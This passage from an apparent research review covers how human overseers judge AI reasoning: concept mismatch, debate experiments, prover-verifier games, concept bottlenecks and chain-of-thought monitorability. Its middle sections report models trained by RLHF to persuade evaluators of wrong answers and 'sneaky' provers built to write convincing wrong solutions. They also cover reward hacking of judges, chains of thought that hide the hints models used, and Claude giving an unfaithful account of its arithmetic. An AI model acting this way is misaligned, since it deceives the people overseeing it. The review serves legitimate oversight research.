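Researchers can't train a probe to find a concept that nobody has labelled, but a missing concept may affect the relationships between concepts that people already have. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat. The traveller navigates by two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole, and expects one to grow whenever the other shrinks. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The traveller can't make sense of this without the concept of depth below the surface of a round Earth.

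The formal definition of frustration compares three directions in a model's activations. Two represent known human concepts, and the third is a feature with no human label. Let *Z* be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to the unlabelled feature, each measured from −1 to 1. The three directions are *frustrated* if *Z* and the product *S*₁*S*₂ have opposite signs.

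In the traveller's case, the two distances oppose each other, so *Z* might be −0.6. Depth opposes both, so *S*₁ might be −0.5 and *S*₂ −0.4. The product of *S*₁ and *S*₂ is +0.2, which has the opposite sign from *Z*. The size of the product measures how strong the frustration is. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers look for the unlabelled feature that gives the largest value.

They get the directions from two systems trained on the same activations. One is a *concept bottleneck model*, which must first estimate the known concepts and then answer using only those estimates. The other is a sparse autoencoder, which supplies the unlabelled features. Many of these features are irrelevant to the task, so the researchers also train an ordinary classifier that isn't restricted to the known concepts, and give more weight to directions that affect its answers. If the classifier assigns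 a case a probability *p*, the weight includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so cases where the classifier is unsure count most.

Parisini and colleagues simulated 50 round worlds and 50 flat ones. With this weighting, measured frustration was higher in the round worlds (p = 0.005), but without it the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A missing concept can do more harm than simply leaving out information. For their simulated data, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that anyone could reach using only the known concepts:

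accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*A*/*B*)

Here *A* is the useful signal in the known concepts, including what can be inferred from them about the missing concept, and *B* is everything that can't be inferred from them, plus noise. Suppose *B* is 1, the known concepts contribute 4 units of signal to *A*, and what can be inferred about the missing concept contributes 1 more. *A* also includes an interaction between the two, which is positive if they favor the same answer and negative if they favor opposite answers. If the interaction adds 2 units, *A* is 7 and the best accuracy is 88.5%; if it subtracts 2, *A* is 3 and the best accuracy is 83.3%. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models and distorted their estimates of the known concepts, but it did not make the task harder for the unrestricted classifier.

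The researchers also tried two real tasks. One was to recognise sarcastic headlines using positive and negative sentiment, which usually oppose each other but both tend to rise with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. The other was to tell gulls from terns using the concepts of white upper parts and gull-like shape, with a solid wing pattern as the third concept. In both tasks, adding the third concept changed the directions that the bottleneck model learned for the first two and made them less frustrated.

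This evidence is thin. The p-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, from only ten overlapping divisions of the data. The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance and knew that it would cause frustration, whereas overseers would have to start with a warning that something is missing and then find out what it is. Parisini and colleagues compare the change in the model to a scientific discovery that makes people rethink old ideas, but their experiments involved no people. Still, this is one of the few methods aimed directly at the first kind of difference, and a warning might be useful to an overseer even without an explanation.

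### Signals that doctors don't see

Medical images seem to offer a clear case of a model detecting something that experts can't. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists don't know how to do. The networks still did well when the researchers heavily degraded the images. Obvious explanations, such as differences in body mass, did not account for the result.

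The doctors in this case have the concept of race but lack the visual cue, so this is the first kind of difference, but in the cue rather than the concept. An overseer who didn't know about the cue would have no reason to check whether a diagnostic model treated patients differently by race.

In 2024, however, William Lotter found that the technical settings used to take and process chest X-rays influenced the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in how the original data had been collected. Adjusting for differences in these settings also reduced a known bias in diagnosis. To that extent, the networks were relying on something any X-ray technician could have named, though nobody expected it to be related to race. This is closer to the third kind of difference, familiar concepts in an unfamiliar combination. It also shows that a signal people can't see at first isn't necessarily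 beyond human understanding.

### How a Claude model adds two numbers

In arithmetic, researchers can compare a model's method directly with its explanation. When Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it found two paths working in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other works out that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

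When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the tracing showed no sign of it. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but learned separately to do arithmetic, without such a guide.

The researchers also intervened on the last-digit path, which gives stronger evidence for it than a probe's accuracy would. The same feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a scientific journal. The journal's year of publication is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

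Other models also do arithmetic in unexpected ways. According to Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 back to February. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes research showing that language models represent numbers along a helix. The distance along a helix can record a number's size, and the position around it can record repeating properties, such as the last digit.

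These mechanisms use concepts that people have, such as last digits and rough sizes, so they belong to the third kind of difference. People can understand them once someone points them out. The helix is only an unfamiliar way to represent a familiar concept. But an overseer who judged Claude's addition by Claude's own explanation would approve a process that Claude didn't use.

Asking the model for a better explanation may not help. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation after answering, which need not involve whatever led to the answer. If the explanation leaves out a cause, readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model ignored that cause while explaining or used it without mentioning it.

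Sometimes a model's internal steps are the ones a person would expect. When the Claude model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first represented Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, the answer became Sacramento. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation. The recognisable steps may therefore be the ones that are easiest to find. Anthropic also warns that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

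### Is a feature like a chunk?

An internal feature resembles a human chunk. Both develop through experience, without anyone choosing them, and the person or model that has them usually can't list them. Both can summarise a pattern and lead to a response. In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver results. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word was not in the text. The model then suggested asking about problems with her vision, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed these features, it suggested asking about her appetite instead, which would fit a different diagnosis. A doctor who recognised the same pattern would do something similar, as did the physicists studied by Chi and colleagues, who thought of energy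 when they saw a block falling from a height.

But the researchers had to decide that these features belonged together. Some were most active on the word "preeclampsia", others on its symptoms, and others on any discussion of it. The model seems to divide what a doctor would treat as one condition into several concepts, which is the fourth kind of difference. Or the method may have produced the division. A sparse autoencoder's training penalises using many features at once, and its designers choose the size of the dictionary. Different choices can split one feature into several or merge several into one.

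The apparent size of a chunk also depends on how it is measured, but psychologists can check its boundaries against people's pauses. A network does the same amount of computation at each step whether or not the material is familiar, so it has no such pauses to check against.

The most important difference is that people need large units because their short-term memory is limited. A model can have many features active at once, and it can represent a whole pattern along with all its parts. When researchers use a sparse autoencoder, the pressure to describe everything with a few items comes mostly from that tool.

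A chess master who recalls a chunk can also recall its contents and put every piece back on its square. A feature's strength is a single number, and researchers usually work out what the feature stands for by looking at the examples that activate it. They can then name it "preeclampsia", for example, but an overseer can't tell from the name which symptoms the model counted or how much each one mattered.

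Chess would be a good place to compare human concepts directly with a model's. Researchers could give the same positions to human masters and a chess network, and test whether pieces that a master recalls together also activate the same feature in the network. If they did, a master could help explain that feature to other people.

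## Experiments with people who oversee AI reasoning

Researchers have studied how people judge AI work by giving them AI answers, arguments and advice on tasks they could not do well alone. These experiments address the problem of oversight more directly than comparing a model's concepts with a chess master's, which would not show whether people who lack those concepts can judge the model's work.

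People can fail at such tasks for at least three reasons. They may lack a fact they could find in a good encyclopedia, such as whether airlines ever flew supersonic passenger planes. They may lack time, for example if they have 45 seconds to check a long calculation. Or they may misunderstand the problem. The physics novice who set two forces equal when a block fell on a spring had the formulas and enough time, but didn't see that the problem was about energy. Ontology mismatch causes this third kind of failure. Most experiments on overseers don't separate the three, so they are weaker evidence about missing concepts than they may seem.

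### Early experiments with AI assistance

OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and its *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws much more often when they saw the critiques. A careful reader with the original text and plenty of time could probably have found many of the same flaws alone, so the critiques may mostly have saved time.

In the same year, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. Part of the improvement may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's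 answer to the rest. This strategy combines what the people and the model know without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning, and it will stop working once models know everything the people know.

Another form of help is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

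*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) tested debate and consultancy on questions about a text that the advisers could read and the judges could not. When the advisers were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. When the advisers were AI models, judges were right about equally often after a debate (78%) and a consultancy (80%), partly because the models of the time were bad at arguing for wrong answers.

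The judges in this experiment lacked some of the facts, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of their mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second debater can fix this by quoting the passage that the first one left out. When researchers later used AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the early benefit of debate may therefore have come from revealing hidden facts.

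### When overseers know that the model is usually right

A consultant who is wrong half the time is useful for an experiment but unrealistic, because overseers normally expect a capable model to be right. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which people knew the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, chatted with a GPT-3.5 model, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was right on three of every four. The chat raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

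Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. This had no clear effect on their overall accuracy, but they did better in the cases where the model was wrong. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. People can do this without knowing the subject, but it would not work if the model's mistakes were consistent.

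The second study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. That group was right 73% of the time, and the group without the list was right 74% of the time. Ten people who did the same research with no AI help scored 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

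Doing their own research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who finds support for one of the model's claims may take it as support for the conclusion, even if the mistake is elsewhere.

More time clearly did not solve the problem, but the study can't show whether the difficulty came from missing facts or missing concepts, because the researchers didn't separate the two. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences best translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in a single word, so a dictionary could settle the answer. A question about the law of evidence may require someone to recognise what kind of case it is, which is harder to look up.

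### Debates in 2025 and 2026

Prior beliefs also affect how much people benefit from debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment on claims about COVID-19 with people who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, but people with mainstream views improved most, by 15.2%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only encouraged exploratory research. About half of the people in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft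 had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the question, each writing three arguments of up to 100 words.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

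The gains from debate on the original question and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. The gain on a different question was not significant, so there is only weak evidence that people learned something they could apply elsewhere. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing. People's confidence was informative. Among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right.

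This is modest evidence in favor of debate. The debate group happened to start ten percentage points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve, and it finished less than eight points above guessing. Results with weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

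These judges, too, mainly lacked facts. Anyone can understand the claim that supersonic airliners existed, and a debater can support it in one sentence. If a claim depended on a concept the judge lacked, the honest debater would have to teach that concept in 300 words while an opponent tried to confuse the judge.

The gap in ability between debaters and judges will also grow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but every method became less reliable as the system being overseen grew stronger.

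### Training on approval

Overseers' mistakes matter more when developers use the overseers' judgements to train a model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they approve of more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF can teach a model to persuade evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

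The researchers studied question answering and programming. They measured how often evaluators approved the model's work, how often it was correct, and the *false positive rate*, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved. To find out whether an imperfect reward caused the problem, they repeated the training with a perfect one, which the model earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test.

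With the perfect reward, the model's work became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect reward. In question answering, the model no longer had an incentive to give good explanations, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence was better justified.

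The difference in reward is enough to explain why people were misled here, without a new gap in concepts. Training on approval can cause problems for overseers even with familiar material, because it favours whatever they fail to notice. One would expect a human simulator to behave this way. The perfect reward is a form of outcome checking, and developers can use it only where a trustworthy test exists.

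In later work, researchers have often used AI judges for training, and some have tried debate as a defence. Carro and colleagues summarise two results from 2026. In the first, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematical reasoning but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the second, training with debate led to less *reward hacking* (earning the reward without doing the intended task) than standard training on AI feedback. It is still unclear whether debate would stop a model from learning to mislead people.

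### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to make its reasoning easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for correct final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the highly trained model as on those from less trained versions.

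The remedy uses a large model, the *prover*, and a small one, the *verifier*. In the main experiments, developers had used about a thousand times less computing power to train the verifier. The procedure works like this:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers. Some are right and some are wrong.
2. Researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. When it scores a solution, it sees the problem and the solution but not the known answer.
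3. They train the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and train the verifier again from its original state. It learns to reject the latest tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find others.
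5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for several rounds.

The reward in step 3 depends on *V*′, which is a solution's score minus the average score in its batch. All the attempts in a batch are for the same problem and in the same role. If *V*′ is positive, the prover receives *V*′ when the solution suits its role and −*V*′ when it doesn't. If *V*′ is zero or negative, the prover receives −1. So when a helpful prover writes a wrong solution that scores above average, the penalty is larger the more convincing the solution is.

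The researchers wanted two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a similar model trying to fool it. Neural networks won't achieve either perfectly, so the researchers looked for improvement over the rounds.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems. However, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*.

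The sneaky prover also improved, as OpenAI illustrates with a problem about ages. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution set up the problem correctly but claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to compare the solution with the problem to find the mistake. People judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that these data come from a pilot study with design flaws.

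The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary training on approval. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. This variant made the verifier somewhat harder to fool, but there was no good evidence that it made solutions easier for people to judge.

Training also became unstable when the verifier had ten thousand times less computing power than the prover, and it produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues say poorly chosen settings might explain this, but they also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the work. If so, this kind of training may not help people once models are far enough ahead of them.

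The people in these tests had too little time. Adults know what addition and multiplication are, and most could check any of the intelligible solutions in a few minutes. The experiment shows that clear writing helps people in a hurry, but it can't show whether a clear solution would help someone who lacks the concepts in it.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a *solver* purely for correct answers. They then train a *translator* to rewrite each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. If the answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained by a method similar to the original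 one.

This removes the tax, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, which translations did 99.8% of the time. The translator could meet this standard by inventing a tidy argument unrelated to what the solver did, as Claude did when it gave the school method to explain its addition. That would be a serious fault for process evaluation, though it may not matter to an overseer who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

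### Forcing decisions through human concepts

Designers can rule out unfamiliar concepts at one point in a model by building a concept bottleneck, as in the experiments on concept frustration. Suppose a model diagnoses skin cancer from photographs of moles. Its first part estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly a photograph shows each of a set of features that doctors have named, such as "plaque" or "scale". Its second part makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor can read the estimates, change any that look wrong, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

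In earlier tests, replacing wrong estimates with correct ones made such models more accurate, but a computer supplied the corrections. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people made the corrections.

The first study involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten images as either malignant melanoma or a harmless growth, with help from a model that used 22 concepts and classified 70% of these images correctly. The participants were right 78% of the time, but they all had the model's help, so the study can't show whether the model made them more accurate.

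Seven of the 12 participants changed at least one concept estimate. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally made the estimates more accurate, but not the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model did not rely on the concepts in the way the participants expected. This is the third kind of difference between ontologies, in which a model combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way, and the bottleneck didn't prevent it.

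Participants agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time when they adjusted a concept and 82% of the time otherwise. Furby and colleagues suggest that adjusting concepts helped people trust the model less blindly. But people probably adjusted concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack each. For 14 of these games a model suggested moves. Its concepts included the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. One version of the model chose the best move 99% of the time in tests, and the researchers had deliberately made another version less accurate (81%). These are the shares of moves that players got right in some of the groups:

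| What players saw | With the accurate model | With the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Concepts they could change, but didn't | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Concepts they could change, and did | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy (p = 0.042) and made players agree with the model more often. Players who changed concepts agreed with the model even more often but did not play significantly better than the others, which suggests that some of the added trust was misplaced.

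This evidence is weak because the tests were one-sided, several p-values were only just below 0.05, and players decided for themselves whether to change anything. Blackjack also suits the method unusually well, because a few simple concepts cover everything a player needs to choose a move. In most fields, nobody has a complete list of the concepts needed. A model confined to an incomplete list would be easier to understand but could not use anything its designers had no name for.

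### How readable are chains of thought?

Most models have no such bottleneck, but they write a *chain of thought*, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer. Overseers can read it if the developer releases it and they can follow it.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful a model's written reasoning is to a less capable reader. They collected 84,396 reasoning texts from 12 openly available models working on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave a much weaker model progressively longer beginnings of each text and asked it to finish the problem each time. The score is the weak model's average accuracy across these lengths. If it could solve a problem only after reading the first half of a text, the score for that text would be about 50%.

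More accurate models tended to write less useful texts, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception, ranking among the most accurate models and first for usefulness. DeepSeek-R1, which came third for usefulness, was another.

Both of those models write long texts that repeat themselves and change direction often. Gemma-3-12B averaged only 686 tokens and OpenReasoning-32B 5,716. A short text may skip steps that a less capable reader needs, while a long one may include them but take too long to read. An overseer who lacks the model's units therefore has to choose between a text with gaps and a long one. The same problem arises in unpacking an argument of five units into 125 steps.

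Roytburg and colleagues had weak models read the texts, and people may have difficulty with different things than those models do. They also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. A summary is easier to read, but it may leave out the hesitations and corrections that would alert an overseer to a problem.

A readable chain of thought may also be misleading. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added hints to questions. In one, when models used a hint, their chains of thought mentioned it in well under 20% of cases.

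### Faithful reasoning and reasoning that someone can monitor

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that the two properties are different, though researchers often treat a faithful chain of thought as one that overseers can use. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the model's internal computation. *Monitorability* also depends on the reader, because a behaviour is monitorable if a particular kind of overseer can detect it more accurately than a simple baseline rule would.

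The first case study, on security flaws in computer code, trained probes on the activations of DeepSeek-14B and found a direction associated with identifying a flaw. Removing this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that part of the stated reasoning affects the model's answer.

A jury of three OpenAI models then rated the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the right answer, but its ratings were accurate only 42% of the time. Rating every analysis "correct" would have been accurate 53% of the time.

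One analysis claimed that a null character in the middle of a text would make a program set aside too little memory for it. The claim is plausible but incorrect, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so they always use the same length. The jury accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. Across all the cases, the two reviewers agreed with each other moderately well, while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

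The jury had the relevant facts, so this study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of a lack of understanding. But the jurors were AI models, and the researchers didn't test whether a particular missing concept caused their mistakes.

The second case study produced the opposite combination of results. The researchers told a model that an expert, such as a "Stanford professor", endorsed a wrong answer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning and knew the right answer could tell in all 22 test cases whether the model had given in. Seven attempts to trace this behaviour to a specific place in the model failed, and the study did not prove that the model's reasoning was faithful. The monitor's perfect score is also less impressive because checking whether the final answer was wrong would have produced the same score.

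Li and colleagues want researchers to list the links between a model's computation, its written reasoning, its answer and the overseer's verdict, and to mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. This would be especially useful where a model's concepts differ from its overseers', because even a completely honest report of the model's reasoning could use concepts that no overseer has. Making that report more faithful would not help anyone judge it.

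### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares overseers who have the same facts and time and differ only in whether they have the relevant concept. Physics would be a good subject for such a study, because researchers already know how to test whether someone groups problems by physical law.

Researchers could recruit students who know the same formulas and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would study the same solved problems for the same number of hours, but one would learn to sort the problems by the physical law used to solve them, and the other by the objects involved, such as springs and slopes. The groups should then do equally well on a test of formulas and algebra but differ greatly on a sorting task.

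Everyone would then judge AI-written solutions with the help of a formula sheet. Some solutions would be correct, so that people couldn't do well by rejecting everything. Some would contain algebra mistakes, and others would apply the wrong law with correct algebra, as the novice did with the falling block. If concepts matter for oversight, the group that learned the physical laws should catch more of the wrong laws than the other group, but about the same number of algebra mistakes. Giving some people in each group much more time would show whether step-by-step checking can make up for a missing concept.

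Human teachers already understand energy and momentum. To run the same experiment on a concept that only a model has, researchers would first need a way to teach it to people.

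## Experiments on teaching people a model's concepts

Teaching a model's concept is harder than teaching a school subject, because nobody knows at the start what the concept is. Schut and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's chess concepts to four of the world's best players. They searched AlphaZero's activations for candidate concepts, discarded nearly all of them, and taught the rest through example positions, without describing the concepts in words.

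### How to find a concept that has no label

With no labels to train a probe on, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead. AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves, and a search then explores how the game might continue after each one. This produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many that it rejects. The researchers assumed that whatever makes the preferred line better corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. They looked for it like this:

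1. They collected positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training chose different moves. A concept that explains the difference is one that AlphaZero learned late, so it is less likely to be elementary.
2. For each position, they took the preferred line and a clearly worse one. They recorded the network's activations at each step *t* of both lines, *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> for the preferred line and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for the worse one.
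3. They looked for a vector *v* that gives the preferred line at least as high a score at every step, so that *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v*·*z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>.
4. Among the vectors that meet all these conditions, they chose the one with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁, which is the sum of the sizes of its entries. This tends to make most of the entries zero.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and at some step they are (4, 7, 2) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 6) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 7 and 3, so it meets the condition with only one nonzero entry. The real layer had 16,384 activations, and each pair of lines added several conditions. The problem is *convex*, which means a computer can reliably find the best solution. However, a vector of zeros would meet the conditions as written here, so a working version needs a further condition, such as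 a minimum gap between the two scores.

Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people already have. The vectors met their conditions on 99% of new examples for chess pieces, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and only 76% for Stockfish's evaluation rules. When the researchers pushed the activations of AlphaZero's network along the vector for a strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme, so the vector affects the choice of move.

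### The teachability filter

Many of the vectors were useless, for example because they applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help another network. For the student, they chose an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move on less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on others.

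A student might improve just by studying a stronger player's moves, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Those students improved much less on the concept's test positions. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

### The novelty filter

A concept that can be taught may be one that people already know. To look for new ones, the researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions each set's activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The raw positions covered almost the same number (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the extra directions don't simply reflect more varied positions.

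The filter itself asks which set of games is better at reconstructing a concept's vector *v*. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the main directions in the activations from human games, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on those from AlphaZero's games. Using *k* directions from each set, the score is:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖*v* − Σβ<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖*v* − Σγ<sub>i</sub>*a*<sub>i</sub>‖²

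The first term is the part of *v* left unexplained by the best combination of human directions, and the second is the part left unexplained by the best combination of AlphaZero's. If *v* has length 1 and the two remainders are 0.30 and 0.25, the score is 0.05. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. About 17 of 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

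This is a fairly weak test of whether a concept is new to people. A concept passes if AlphaZero's games reconstruct it even slightly better than human games do, so human games might still capture most of it. The comparison also seems to favour AlphaZero's games, because the researchers found the vectors in activations from those games. People may also understand ideas they rarely play. A grandmaster might know about a slow plan but avoid it because time is limited.

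### Four grandmasters

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part, working at home. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, and the trial had three phases:

1. The player spent two hours on 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, choosing a move and writing down the reasoning behind it.
2. The player spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred line for each of these puzzles, along with its main alternatives.
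3. The player spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together. The researchers counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice and the player's notes did not give incorrect reasons for it.

The preprint gives the scores as percentages. The version published in 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the counts behind them:

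| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's second score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. Either way, that player solved just one more than before.

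### One concept in detail

The first player to study one of the concepts solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, the player, a grandmaster, developed a bishop to e3, which is a natural move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 instead. Black chases it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the same square the grandmaster chose.

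The black king is less safe now that Black's pawn has moved, even though White seems to have gained nothing. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for two less valuable pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better with the pawn on h6, but White would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" because it provoked the weakness.

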